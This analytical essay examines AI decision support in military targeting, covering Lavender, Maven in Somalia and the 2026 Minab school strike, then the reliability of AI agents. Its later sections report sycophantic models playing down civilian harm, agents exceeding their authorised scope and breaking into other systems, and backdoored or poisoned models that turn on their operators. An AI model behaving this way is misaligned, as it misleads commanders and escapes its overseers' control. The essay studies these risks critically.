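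The Jewish Institute for National Security of America, a Washington think tank generally supportive of Israel, found a flaw in Gospel's training data after that war. The data included examples of targets but not of non-targets, because the military had discarded the intelligence that analysts examined and rejected. A model needs those rejected cases to learn to distinguish a command post from a civilian building, and its developers need them to measure its false alarm rate. An official of the institute hoped that the military had since fixed the problem.

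Lavender scores people. The main account comes from six Israeli intelligence officers who spoke anonymously to the Israeli outlets +972 Magazine and Local Call, which shared the testimony with The Guardian in April 2024. They said Lavender at one point listed as many as 37,000 Palestinian men as linked to Hamas or Palestinian Islamic Jihad. The military approved it for widespread use after checking a sample of the list and finding 90% correct.

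That 90% is the share of flags that were correct, which was 27% in the example above. If it held for the whole list, about 3,700 of the 37,000 men had no such link. Such a high share would also be remarkable. A program that reached 90% in the example city while still finding 1,800 combatants could wrongly flag only 200 of the 98,000 other residents, or about one in 490. Lavender may have been that accurate, perhaps because it started from people already under suspicion, or the check may have been lenient. If the checkers relied on the same intelligence that produced the scores, they would have confirmed some of the mistakes in it.

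The figure also applies only to the threshold in use when the military drew the sample. The officers described constant pressure for more targets, and a lower threshold would have produced more of them, with a higher error rate. A link to Hamas's military wing may also be loose enough to include people who were not fighters.

One officer said he spent 20 seconds on each target and reviewed dozens a day, adding nothing except "a stamp of approval". At that speed, one person could review all 37,000 names in about 206 hours. Twenty seconds is enough to read a name and a score, but hardly enough to look for the kind of independent evidence that raised 27% to 87% in the example. Reviewers also accept wrong flags when they have more time, but that is a separate problem.

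The Israeli military disputes this account. It said it doesn't use an AI system to identify terrorist operatives or predict whether someone is one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources, and said its directives require analysts to examine each target independently and verify that it is lawful. Part of the disagreement is about wording, since The Guardian also called Lavender a database, though an AI-powered one. The rest is about how analysts reviewed targets in practice. Neither the directives nor the accounts of six anonymous officers can establish how often analysts made independent checks or how common 20-second reviews were.

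In 2026 the newspaper Haaretz obtained internal documents about Server in the Sky, software aboard Israel's Hermes drones that automatically detects and classifies targets. It reported that the military used the software extensively over Gaza, which makes it hard to describe AI as marginal to Israeli targeting. But Server in the Sky finds objects in drone video, whereas Lavender scores people, so the documents don't confirm what the officers said about Lavender. Nadibaidze, Bode and Zhang (2024), in *AI in Military Decision Support Systems*, warn that without privileged access it is difficult to identify the precise role of an AI decision support system in any particular use of force.

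### Civilian deaths in Somalia

In December 2017, Maven's image recognition reached an airbase in Somalia where American special forces were stationed. Its developers had trained the first models on thousands of hours of drone video from the country. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), a study for the monitoring group Airwars, compared reported civilian harm in the two years before Maven's arrival with the two years after.

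Airwars counted 64 strikes attributed to US forces in the period before Maven and 153 in the period after. The minimum number of civilians killed rose from 25 to 79, according to Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026). The share of strikes that reportedly killed or injured civilians rose from roughly one in seven to more than one in five.

Most of the increase came from the larger number of strikes. At the earlier rate of 0.39 deaths per strike, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians, so the additional strikes account for about 35 of the 54 additional deaths. The other 19 came from a rise in deaths per strike to 0.52. Either a tool that finds targets faster or a government decision to bomb more could explain the additional strikes.

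The Intercept (2019) reports that President Trump designated parts of Somalia "areas of active hostilities" in March 2017. This loosened rules that had required near certainty that the target was present and that no civilians would be harmed. The administration also let officers lower in the chain of command approve strikes, and it relied more on private contractors. Any of these changes could have raised both the number of strikes and the deaths per strike without any AI. The March decision also came nine months before Maven, so the period before Maven includes strikes under two sets of rules.

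The counts also have weaknesses. Airwars relies heavily on local reports and, according to a critique published by Hiiraan Online, attributes other forces' strikes to the United States. Airwars' page *US Forces in Somalia* puts civilian deaths from declared or likely American actions since 2007 at 91 to 167. The study's two minimums total 104 in four years, so the study probably includes allegations that the page's stricter total leaves out. This would distort the comparison only if the share of doubtful cases changed around December 2017, which is possible. The Pentagon's figures are no more reliable. Until Amnesty International investigated five American strikes in Somalia in 2019 and reported 14 civilian deaths, the Pentagon had maintained that its strikes there killed no civilians.

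The design therefore can't separate AI's effect from that of the policy changes. The study acknowledges that other factors contributed and that the Pentagon rarely discloses which strikes used AI. *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (Shabibi, 2026), the version published by The Intercept, makes the narrower claim that there is no evidence that Maven reduced harm or made targeting more accurate. The data support that claim, but they are also consistent with Maven having prevented some deaths while the campaign became more violent for other reasons. The article includes no Pentagon reply. A Palantir spokesperson said Maven's technology is critical to "the protection of civilians in the case of war", but offered no figures.

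A stronger study would compare strikes that used Maven with similar strikes that didn't, in the same months and under the same rules. Only the Pentagon could supply the records, and it has rarely linked Maven to individual strikes. One exception came after strikes in Iraq in early 2024, when Central Command's technology chief, Schuyler Moore, said Maven had helped identify the targets. The Pentagon later accepted that the strikes had caused one civilian casualty, whom Airwars identified as Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student.

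### How better recognition could reduce harm

Better recognition could still save lives. If the program in the example city wrongly flagged 1% of civilians instead of 5%, wrong flags would fall from 4,900 to 980 and it would find just as many combatants. Software that watches a drone feed could also warn an officer that three people have just walked into a building, which a tired analyst might miss. Lauren Spink of the Center for Civilians in Conflict, a group that campaigns for fewer civilian casualties, thinks AI could help militaries improve their record but agrees that humans should remain accountable, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Can AI Help Targeteers Curb Civilian Casualties?*.

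Software that detects civilians is a different product from software that finds launchers. The Lieber Institute's *Warification and the Illusion of Precision* argues that developers have optimised targeting systems to select and nominate targets rather than to limit civilian harm. A developer whose customer judges software by how many targets it finds has little reason to collect 10,000 labelled images of children, market stalls and ambulances. To test whether software could protect civilians, a military could run it on archived footage of strikes where investigators later established who was present, and count the civilians it found that the analysts had missed.

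## The Minab school strike

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war against Iran, missiles destroyed the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in the south of the country, killing more than 100 children. American planners appear to have chosen the building because an old intelligence record listed it as a naval facility of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, the elite wing of Iran's military. The mistake probably started with this once-correct record, which nobody had updated, rather than with software misreading an image.

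The Pentagon has not published its inquiry, and most of the evidence on the strike's causes comes from people who spoke to reporters anonymously. The fullest account is Bloomberg's September investigation, which the Los Angeles Times ran as *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026). Its main sources are officials who took part in the inquiry. They are closer to the facts than anyone else who has talked, but they described only some of the findings, and readers can't check what they left out.

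### The missiles and the dead

There is strong evidence that the missiles were American. Bellingcat, an open-source research group, authenticated a video of a Tomahawk cruise missile striking next to the school and identified fragments from the site that Iranian state media had shown. ProPublica reports that the United States is the only party to the war known to have Tomahawks. A preliminary military inquiry also found the United States at fault, according to a March New York Times article in the Oman Observer, *U.S. at fault in Strike on School in Iran, Preliminary Inquiry Says*. President Trump first blamed Iran, and in late June he said, "I don't think it was us" (Associated Press, 2026).

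Officials told Bloomberg that two Tomahawks hit the school and its grounds, though the Associated Press still listed the number of munitions as unknown in July. Satellite images show at least seven explosions along a line of about 325 metres, according to The Business Standard's *Bombed Iranian girls' school had vivid website and yearslong online presence*, so the school was one of several buildings hit. Common Dreams' *Deep-Dive Investigation Examines Minab School Bombing* reports that a United Nations fact-finding mission concluded the school was "the intended point of impact". If so, the missiles hit the building planners had selected, and more accurate missiles would not have prevented this.

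Counts of the dead differ. Iranian state media reported 182 deaths, comprising 168 children and 14 teachers. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported at least 175 deaths in March. In early April, Minab's prosecutor announced a lower final toll of 156. *Pentagon Plans To Withhold Report on Minab School Massacre Past Midterms* (DeCamp, 2026) breaks this down into 120 pupils, 26 teachers, seven parents, a bus driver, a clinic technician and a teacher's unborn child. Amnesty International also puts the toll at 156, including 120 children. In September, Bloomberg reported more than 150 dead, at least 123 of them children.

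The US government has not confirmed any of these figures. The journalist Banafsheh Zand told Fox News in March that they came only from the Iranian regime (Fox News, *Hegseth announces Pentagon probe into deadly strike on Iranian school*). Airwars has since recorded the names and ages of the dead and counted more than 100 schoolchildren (Airwars, *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a US strike*). The prosecutor's count also seems more credible than the first, since an Iranian official had little reason to lower Iran's figure unless the new one was more accurate.

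### An old record and an unlinked database

In 2013 the school and the military base were part of one compound. By 2016 a fence separated them and the school had its own entrance, according to Straight Arrow News' *US commanders ignored warnings before approving strike that hit Iranian school*. A 2018 image shows brightly painted walls and a football pitch. The school also had a website. These facts are well established, because anyone can buy the satellite images. Admiral Cooper of Central Command told Congress in May that the school was on an active cruise-missile base. That may be true of the surrounding land, but it doesn't explain why planners aimed at the school.

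An American intelligence analyst noticed the changes and recorded them in 2019, according to *U.S. analyst's missed remark surfaced in inquiry into deadly Iran school strike* (2026), another Bloomberg report, published in the Los Angeles Times. The analyst used a digital tool that was not linked to the official target database, and the remarks never reached commanders. Staff reviewed the building several more times over the following years without updating the database. These details all come from unnamed sources. The New York Times and CNN heard similar accounts, which supports the report, but their sources may all have known the findings of the same inquiry.

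The official database, the Modernized Integrated Database (MIDB), holds the national lists of targets and of places that forces must not strike. It dates from the 1980s, and people often have to enter changes by hand. In 2020 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, called it "unable to meet current needs". Its planned successor, the Machine-Assisted Analytic Rapid-Repository System (MARS), would automate more of the work but is years behind schedule. Both are in use, and MIDB is still the authority under Pentagon targeting doctrine revised in April 2026. Historically, at least two systems that analysts use to comment on imagery have not been connected to MIDB. Most of this is better supported than the story of the 2019 remarks, because it comes from a government audit and a doctrine document that Bloomberg reviewed.

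Keeping such a database current takes a lot of work. When relations with North Korea worsened in 2017, the intelligence agencies began updating several thousand old targets there and took more than a year to finish the critical ones. In the mid-2010s, some targeting data for Syria were 10 or 20 years old.

The age of the information on Minab is less certain. The New York Times reported that targeting officials used seven-year-old imagery, and NDTV's *An AI 'Kill Chain' Was Behind US Strikes On Iranian School* adds that the imagery didn't show the school. But pictures from about 2019 should have shown the fence, the separate entrance and the painted walls. CNN's sources said that much of the intelligence behind the opening targets was more than ten years old, which would better explain why the school was missing. Alternatively, the planners may have had adequate pictures that nobody looked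 at closely, in which case newer photographs might not have helped.

### Checks before the strike

Staff had several more chances to catch the error in the weeks before the war. When targeting data from the Defense Intelligence Agency are old, intelligence officers should verify them against newer imagery, according to the Oman Observer. Reviewers also normally check each target 24 to 48 hours before a strike, as Albergotti (2026) explains in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*. If they see an anomaly, they can ask for computer-vision software to compare old and new satellite images. The military experts Albergotti consulted didn't know whether anyone had done so for Minab.

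The most serious allegation is that commanders knew the records were old. CNN reported in July that the databases carried warnings about outdated intelligence on Iranian targets, and that senior commanders bypassed the warnings, according to two sources for "expediency". According to *US officers ignored intelligence alerts before fatal school strike in Iran* (Aydogan, 2026), analysts had updated mobile and higher-threat sites first, which left fixed sites largely unverified. That order makes some sense, because a launcher's old position is useless once it has moved, but a building can become a school without its coordinates changing. The White House neither confirmed nor denied CNN's account, which rests on three unnamed sources.

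Commanders can also order target vetting, which doctrine makes optional. Officials check the intelligence behind a target, look at new imagery and review any disagreement about what the target is. A former senior intelligence official told Bloomberg that skipping it on the opening day of a campaign would be "unthinkable". Centcom vetted targets before the war, but it remains unclear whether it used this process, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*. If it did, officials missed a school with a football pitch and a website, which would be more worrying than if they had skipped the vetting.

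Nobody from the Pentagon's civilian harm mitigation teams reviewed the site either, officials told Bloomberg. These teams map the civilians around a target, assess who is likely to be there and suggest less dangerous ways to strike. Human Rights Watch (2026) counts such advisers among the improvements US forces had made in recent years. Their reviews weren't mandatory but had become routine. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth then cut the teams by roughly 90%. Bloomberg, CNN and ProPublica all report that Centcom's team went from ten people to one.

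It is harder to judge how much the cuts mattered at Minab. Officials had also decided to keep the team out of planning and operations, so even a fully staffed team might not have seen the file. Bloomberg found it unclear whether a review would have raised doubts. Still, a team whose job is to find civilians near a target would have had good reason to look for schools.

### What staff expected from Maven

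The Minab site was entered into Maven with its old classification, and Maven included it among the recommended targets for the first day. In past conflicts, staff took hours to prepare such lists and assess how each target served the operation's aims. In preparing for the Iran war, they did much of this in several minutes.

Officials in the inquiry told Bloomberg that some Centcom personnel relied too much on Maven's AI and expected it to flag stale or inconsistent intelligence. It is unclear from the officials' account why the personnel expected this. Palantir, which builds Maven, replied that it is not responsible for the data in the system or for "identifying intelligence deficiencies", and that nothing shows Maven caused the error at Minab. Two people familiar with its contracts agreed that the government is mainly responsible for the quality of the data. They also said that users of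 such tools often come to understand them differently from how the contract describes them.

Palantir's reply and the officials' account could both be true. Maven may have done everything the contract required while staff skipped a check because they assumed the software was doing it.

This account is also hard to reconcile with CNN's. If the databases already carried warnings about old records, Maven might have displayed them, and the staff would have had the alert they were waiting for. Or the warnings might have stayed in the databases, where someone working mainly in Maven wouldn't see them. The public evidence doesn't show which happened.

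After the strike, Palantir gave Maven new functions that re-examine the intelligence on a target and look for reasons to disqualify it. They have caught some anomalies, according to a person familiar with the work, so some version of the check that staff expected was probably feasible before the war. But without knowing how many errors the new functions miss, nobody can tell whether they would have caught the one at Minab. The functions also give staff more reason to expect Maven to find such errors, which may lead them to look less carefully themselves.

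### Blaming people or AI

Albergotti's sources, who include former military officials, blame people rather than AI for the strike. They say the Minab compound was probably on a target list that the United States had compiled over decades, and that the military mostly uses AI to identify unknown or moving targets. Albergotti adds that AI would have been unlikely to make this mistake, because an internet search could have found the school.

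The evidence supports the first part of this argument. Every detailed account traces the error to an outdated classification, and no public evidence shows that an AI model first identified the school as a military site. The New York Times (2026) reported that Claude doesn't directly create targets but helps identify points of interest.

The claim that AI wouldn't have made the mistake is weaker. A model might have found the school by searching the web, but only if someone had set it that task. If it had worked only from the old record, it would have had little to indicate that the record was wrong.

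Albergotti also wrote in March, six months before Bloomberg reported that investigators had found over-reliance on AI. That finding is itself a criticism of staff for trusting the software to do something it may never have been designed to do. The two explanations mostly describe different stages of the same failure. According to The Decoder, Shanahan, Project Maven's former director, told Bloomberg that there is no excuse for a command that fails to verify its intelligence. He also described targeting as a neglected career and said that by 2017 he could barely find people to fill jobs.

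### The pace of the campaign

American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. Officials had been developing possible Iranian targets for several years and reportedly added hundreds of locations in the weeks before the attack, according to Newswav's *Old intelligence and AI?*, which relays The Washington Post's reporting. The pace of the strikes therefore doesn't show how long anyone had to review each target.

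The review time per target depends on how many people did the work and when they started. Suppose 50 people spent three weeks reviewing 1,000 targets, working eight hours every day. Each target would get 8.4 hours of review. If ten people did all the work in the last two days, at 12 hours a day, each target would get about 14 minutes. The Pentagon has not published the real figures.

The rush to prepare targets still mattered. Officials told Bloomberg that the demand for an overwhelming assault left less time to finalise targets. According to IBTimes UK's *'Maximum Lethality, Not Tepid Legality'*, Pentagon leaders repeatedly pressed for targets just before the war. With more time, analysts might have reviewed the fixed sites they had put off. But the record had been wrong for about ten years, and the reviews after the 2019 remarks had not corrected it, so more time would not have helped a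 reviewer who only reread the same file.

### Several approvals of one record

A planned strike traditionally passes through intelligence analysts, imagery specialists, targeting officers, lawyers, commanders and launch crews. Each could read the Minab file carefully and still approve the strike if they relied on the file's classification of the building.

Suppose 1,000 files include 20 that wrongly describe a civilian building as military. Four reviewers check them in turn, each using separate evidence and each catching half of the errors that remain. About one wrong file gets through. If all four read only the file, all 20 get through. With $n$ wrong files and $k$ independent reviewers who each catch a share $c$ of the errors, the number that survive is

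$$n(1-c)^k$$

A fifth independent reviewer would halve the number again in this example, while a fifth reader of the same file would change nothing.

Software that takes its classifications from MIDB relies on the same information as a person who consults the database. If Maven ranks a building highly because the database lists it as a Revolutionary Guard facility, and a person approves it for the same reason, that person has met the formal requirement for a human in the loop without adding any information. Better software or a more attentive officer would fix this only if one of them used another source, such as a current photograph or a map.

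Such a check could be automatic. Some targeting experts want software to compare target records with public sources such as Google Maps and send anomalies to a person. The Pentagon introduced a similar effort using AI agents in June. At Minab, this could have helped more than another person's approval. But public maps have gaps, and an enemy could add false schools to the maps, so a person would still have to judge the anomalies.

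Human approval can still be useful. Staff skipped, or may have skipped, several checks in which people would have gathered new evidence. Minab is also a single case that became known because it went so badly. Reviewers may have removed other wrongly classified buildings from the list before the war, and only the Pentagon could say how many.

### The UN finding and the unpublished inquiry

In September, the UN mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed the war crime of launching indiscriminate attacks at Minab and in a strike on the town of Lamerd, according to Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery*. On Minab, the mission concluded that the United States had failed to do everything feasible to verify that the school was a military target, and that this "went beyond negligence". The finding isn't binding. According to Zee News' *Did AI and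 preventable intelligence errors cause the Minab school strike*, a White House spokeswoman replied that the UN Human Rights Council had "accomplished nothing for human rights" and that only Iran had committed war crimes in the conflict. Neither remark addresses how planners verified the target.

The Pentagon's own inquiry began in March under an Air Force general from outside Centcom. Egypt Independent reports that, according to members of Congress, he submitted a first version of his report in April and Centcom has held it since. Cooper said on 19 May that the investigation was "coming to an end" (Bloomberg Government, *Iranian Girls School Investigation Near End, Centcom Chief Says*, 2026). In mid-October Hegseth's advisers were planning to withhold the report until after the 3 November elections at the earliest, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school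 strike past November midterms*.

A defence bill in the House of Representatives would require the Pentagon to give the report to the House Armed Services Committee within 30 days of its completion. The deadline could achieve little if the Pentagon keeps describing the investigation as ongoing, as it did in October. *Pressure mounts on US defense chief after Republican election rout*, by Dunlop and Acayan, reports that Democrats won both houses of Congress in November and promised vigorous oversight of the department. There was still no news of the report's release in the days after the election. A full version could show whether Centcom ordered the optional vetting and whether anyone using Maven could see the warnings in the databases.

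## Reliability of language models and AI agents

An old record seems to have caused the mistake at Minab, but language models can make errors even when the records are correct. AI agents can act on those errors before anyone sees them.

A high benchmark score doesn't show that a model can safely work alone. Suppose two models each score about 80% on a benchmark that runs each question once. If the 100 questions were run again, a steady model would get the same 80 right, while an erratic one would have an 80% chance on every question, so its mistakes would change from run to run. A headquarters could learn which questions the steady model gets wrong and give those to an analyst. With the erratic model, the analyst would have to check every answer.

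*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor et al., 2026) looked for such differences in 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026, the newest of which included GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. It used two benchmarks. GAIA has 165 tasks that require an agent to browse the web, handle files and reason over several steps. τ-bench simulates airline customer service, in which an agent can issue refunds and change bookings. Neither benchmark resembles targeting, so the results describe how general-purpose agents behave but can't be used to estimate how often they would make mistakes in a headquarters.

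### Different results on repeated runs

The researchers ran each task five times. If $\hat p_t$ is the share of runs in which an agent succeeds on task $t$, and there are $T$ tasks, its consistency score is

$$C=\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}(2\hat p_t-1)^2$$

A task scores 1 for consistency if the agent always solves it or always fails it. The score is 0.36 if the agent solves the task four times in five, and 0.04 if it solves it three times in five. Over many runs, a model that always solves the same 80% of tasks would score 1, while a model that solves each task 80% of the time would score 0.36, although both are right equally often.

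Consistency was low for all 15 models, including the newest, even though the researchers turned off deliberate randomness wherever the models allowed it. Small rounding differences and server load can still change an answer. Agents also tended to choose similar kinds of action on each run but in a different order, which would make it harder for an investigator to reconstruct a mistake by rerunning the system. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because larger models can find more ways to approach a task.

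If an officer asks a model the same factual question three times and gets two different answers, at least one is wrong, and the officer knows to check. Agreement is weaker evidence that the answers are right, because a model can fail in every run. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, by METR, a research organisation that tests AI agents, reports results for tasks that take a human expert between 90 minutes and three hours. GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of them, always failed on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. Running GPT-5 again would help only on the tasks with mixed results.

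### Rephrased requests

An agent may also fail because a user words a request differently, such as saying "end my plan" instead of "cancel my subscription". Rabanser and colleagues reworded each instruction in five ways that kept its meaning and compared success rates before and after. Many models did worse on the reworded instructions, by widely varying amounts. The newest models generally showed modest improvements.

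Most of the same agents did nearly as well as before when their tools timed out or returned errors with a probability of 20%, and when date formats and field names were changed in a separate test. Rewording a request affected them more than these technical problems did. In a headquarters, two officers with the same question could get different answers because they worded it differently.

The rewording score may also understate the problem, because it is the success rate on reworded tasks divided by the rate on the original tasks. If rewording turned ten right answers into wrong ones and ten wrong answers into right ones, the score would still be perfect.

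### Confidence and fluent mistakes

If a model could identify the cases it was likely to get wrong, it could pass them to a person. To test this, the researchers asked each agent to rate its confidence after finishing a task. Recent models were noticeably better calibrated than earlier ones, meaning that their confidence more closely matched how often they were right, and Claude models did particularly well. This is progress compared with the Air Force's 2021 targeting program, which was badly overconfident.

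Calibration alone doesn't show an officer which answers to check. A model that is right 80% of the time and attaches 80% confidence to every answer is perfectly calibrated, but its scores don't separate right answers from wrong ones. An officer with 100 such answers and time to check 30 would find about six of the 20 errors. If the model tended to give lower confidence to its wrong answers, the officer might find 16 by checking the 30 answers with the lowest scores.

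This ability to separate right answers from wrong ones has generally improved on the airline tasks but not on GAIA, where it got worse in some of the newest models. GAIA's tasks are more open-ended, which makes them more like intelligence work.

Some of the agents' apparent overconfidence came from errors in the tests. Of the 50 original airline tasks, 24 had errors such as wrong answer keys, so an agent could be confident and correct but still be marked wrong. When the researchers removed those tasks, calibration improved for most agents, but consistency and robustness did not reliably improve.

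Confidence scores are least helpful with hallucinations, because an invented name or date reads as smoothly as a real one. In an Anthropic survey of more than 80,000 people, the most common concern about AI was unreliability, which included hallucinations and the work of checking for them. The survey doesn't measure how often models hallucinate, and neither does GAIA, which counts wrong answers of every kind.

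A model's hallucination rate on one kind of question is a poor guide to its rate on another. A model that answers trivia well may still invent details when it summarizes 40 reports about a warehouse. Longer texts are also more likely to contain an error. If each of 20 sentences in a briefing had a 99% chance of being true, and the errors were independent, about 18% of such briefings would contain at least one false sentence. A 90% confidence score for the whole briefing wouldn't show the commander which sentence to doubt.

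The same difficulty arises with longer work. OpenAI's researchers often have to supervise agents closely because work that looks finished can contain mistakes that take substantial correction, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks*.

### Telling commanders what they want to hear

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to give the answer its user seems to want. Developers train models partly on people's ratings of their answers, and people often prefer agreement. Rosen and Anderson-Samways, in *AI Decision Support Systems*, warn that a military system might play down its estimate of civilian harm when an accurate one would complicate the mission. They note that experiments have found such behaviour in advanced models, but give no rate for it. Rabanser and colleagues do not measure sycophancy.

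A sycophantic model can pass a consistency test. If an officer asks it to confirm that a vehicle is a launcher, it may agree on every run. Two officers who share a suspicion could each ask the model and mistake its agreement for independent confirmation.

A military could measure how much an officer's opinion sways a model by giving the model the same file several times and changing only the stated opinion. In one version the officer suspects a launcher, in another a crane, and in a third the officer offers no view. Since the evidence is identical, any systematic difference between the answers comes from the officer's opinion. The results would also show whether neutral wording would be an easy fix.

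### Staying within the authority given

An agent can finish its task correctly and still do something that nobody authorised. In the airline tests, agents had to check customers' identities, charge the right amounts, avoid unauthorised changes and resist attempts to get round company policy. The newest models broke these rules much less often than older ones. Wrong charges and refunds were the most common violation, and severe violations were rare. Another language model judged the violations, so the counts may contain errors.

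Rabanser and colleagues exclude these results from their overall reliability score because an average can hide rare disasters. An agent that behaves well 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe 1% of the time would still have an excellent average.

In 2026, AI agents from several leading laboratories acted outside their authorised scope, in some cases by breaking into other organisations' systems. After one such incident in July, OpenAI built a test of whether a model goes beyond its intended scope when given a difficult or impossible task. GPT-5.6 Sol, tested without the safeguards OpenAI uses in its products, went beyond the authorised target in 48% of cases, while the newer GPT-6 Astra did so in none.

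This is a large improvement in the behaviour that caused the trouble. But OpenAI both designed the test and reported the result, and a model can pass a test based on one incident and still overstep in other ways. The limits in a headquarters are also less clear than a list of permitted computers. An officer might tell an agent to find out who is in a building tonight, and the agent might redirect a drone that another unit needs. Whether that exceeds its authority depends on orders the agent may never have seen. Withholding access to the drone's controls is a more dependable protection, because the agent then cannot redirect the drone however badly it misreads its instructions.

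### Poisoned data and false inputs

The airline and GAIA tests exclude deliberate attacks, which an army has to expect. Rosen and Anderson-Samways describe several kinds. An enemy might corrupt a model's training data so that the model makes subtle mistakes that are hard to detect later. Someone might also tamper with a model so that it behaves normally until a particular trigger appears and then works against its operators. Research suggests that such hidden behaviour can survive standard safety measures, including tests by people trying to provoke it. An enemy could also feed the model false sensor readings during an operation, without altering the model itself.

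High average reliability gives little protection against an opponent who can choose the inputs. A model that misreads one image in 10,000 would look excellent in a test on random images. But if the opponent discovers what the misread images have in common and can reproduce it on every launcher, the error rate on launchers could approach 100%.

Comparing independent sources helps, as it does with decoys. Restricting who can alter the training data and the model also helps, though much of the data used to train commercial language models comes from outside the military.

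A model can fail without enemy interference if its training rewarded slightly the wrong thing. Rosen and Anderson-Samways give the example of a system that learns to favour low-value targets because they are easy to confirm. Such a system could produce a poor target list even if each recommendation were accurate. They also cite models' tendency to escalate in simulated nuclear crises.

### Small errors over many steps

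An agent has more chances to fail on a longer task. If each step succeeds independently with probability $p$ and the agent cannot recover from a mistake, it completes $n$ steps correctly with probability $p^n$.

| Success per step | 10 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 90% | 37% | under 0.01% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 37% |
| 99.99% | 99.9% | 99% | 90% |

An agent that is 99% reliable at each step fails most 100-step tasks. Cutting its error rate tenfold lets it do tasks ten times as long at the same success rate, which is one reason small improvements in a model can greatly extend what it can do.

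Checking for errors and repeating failed steps can make an agent much more reliable. Suppose each step has a 99% chance of success, a check after each step catches 90% of errors, and the agent repeats any step where the check finds an error, with the same chance of success. Each step then ends correctly about 99.9% of the time, and the chance of completing 100 steps correctly rises from 37% to about 90%. If the check catches only half of the errors, the chance is about 60%.

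A single check at the end achieves less. Of 1,000 tasks, about 366 would end correctly and 634 would not. A final check that caught 90% of the wrong results and passed all the right ones would let 63 wrong results through, so about 15% of the accepted results would be wrong. The agent would also have to redo the 571 tasks that failed the check.

These figures hold only if the check doesn't make the same mistakes as the agent. A model that misreads a report may misread it again when reviewing its own work. Recovery also requires a step that someone can undo, such as editing a paragraph, rather than one like firing a shell.

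Independence between steps is also a strong assumption. In 100 tasks of 100 steps each, a 1% failure rate means about 100 failed steps. These would spoil about 63 tasks if they were scattered at random, but only ten if they all fell in the same ten difficult tasks. The formula shows how errors can build up, but it can't predict how a particular agent will perform.

### Time horizons at 50%, 80% and 99%

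METR measures performance on long tasks directly. It pays professionals to attempt tasks, mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records how long they take. It then runs an agent on each task, usually six times, and fits a curve relating the agent's success to the time humans need. The human time at which the curve crosses 50% is the agent's 50% time horizon. The time horizon measures how hard a task the agent can manage, not how long it can run by itself.

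In May 2026, METR reported that an early version of Claude Mythos Preview had a time horizon of at least 16 hours at 50% success, but only about 3 hours at 80%. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* gives 4 hours at 80%. METR calls any measurement above 16 hours unreliable because too few of the tasks it was using are that long.

A gap of this size is normal. METR's original paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), found 80% horizons four to six times shorter than 50% horizons. The philosopher Toby Ord offered a simple explanation in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025). If an agent has the same chance of failing in each minute of human working time, its success falls like the quantity of a radioactive substance, and the 50% horizon $h$ is its half-life. The chance of completing a task of length $t$ is then

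$$S(t)=2^{-t/h}$$

Under this model, the task length at which an agent succeeds 80% of the time is about a third of the length at which it succeeds 50% of the time. An agent that succeeds at half of 16-hour tasks would succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about 5 hours, and 99% of the time only on tasks of 14 minutes.

Recent agents do worse at 80% than the model predicts. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* lists METR's values for several models as of 6 October 2026. METR reported the Mythos figures in May.

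| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon predicted by a constant failure rate | Measured 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.9 hours | 95 minutes | 49 minutes |
| GPT-5.2 | 5.9 hours | 114 minutes | 66 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 12 hours | 3.9 hours | 70 minutes |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early) | at least 16 hours | at least 5 hours | about 3 hours |

The uncertainty is large. For Claude Opus 4.6, the 95% interval runs from 5.3 to 60.6 hours at 50% success and from 27 to 170 minutes at 80%.

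METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon. Measuring one would require many more very short tasks, and a few broken tasks could distort the result. Extending the type of curve METR uses through the two Mythos figures gives about four minutes at 99%, less than Ord's 14 minutes. This estimate extrapolates far beyond the data, but both methods give a 99% horizon of only minutes for a model with a 50% horizon of 16 hours or more.

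### Where in a task agents fail

Ord later changed his mind, concluding in 2026 that an agent's failure rate probably falls as a task goes on rather than staying constant. Zhao (2026) argues in *Within-task hazards of AI agents* that time-horizon curves cannot establish that the rate falls.

Someone who sees only an agent's combined success curve for easy and hard tasks might conclude that the agent becomes safer as it proceeds, even if its failure rate within each task is constant. Suppose half the tasks at every length are hard and half are easy, and the agent has a half-life of one hour on the hard ones and 100 hours on the easy ones. Its overall success rate is 52% for four-hour tasks and 47% for eight-hour tasks. The drop is small because at these lengths the agent fails nearly all the hard tasks but still completes most of the easy ones.

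Zhao's solution is to use repeated runs of the same task. If an agent's failure rate is constant, four one-hour runs expose it to as much risk as one four-hour run. Requiring success on all four runs should therefore shorten the 50% horizon by a factor of four, even if some tasks are harder than others. An analysis by Merlet Echavarría, which Zhao cites, found that this requirement shortened the horizon in METR's data by a factor of only about 2.3 to 2.4.

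This suggests that agents become more likely to fail later in a task, the opposite of Ord's revised view. Zhao's estimates suggest the same for five leading models in METR's older data, but in the newer data the result depends on how METR obtained the human times. The runs may also agree simply because human time is a loose measure of how hard a task is for an AI. To settle the question, researchers would have to test the same task at several lengths.

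Whether agents mostly fail early or late in a task matters for supervision. A person could watch the start and then leave if most failures came early, but would miss most of them if they came late.

### Test tasks and real work

METR's tasks are self-contained and can be scored by a computer, unlike most military work. The human completion times come from people who are new to the problem, so someone who already knows the work would often be faster.

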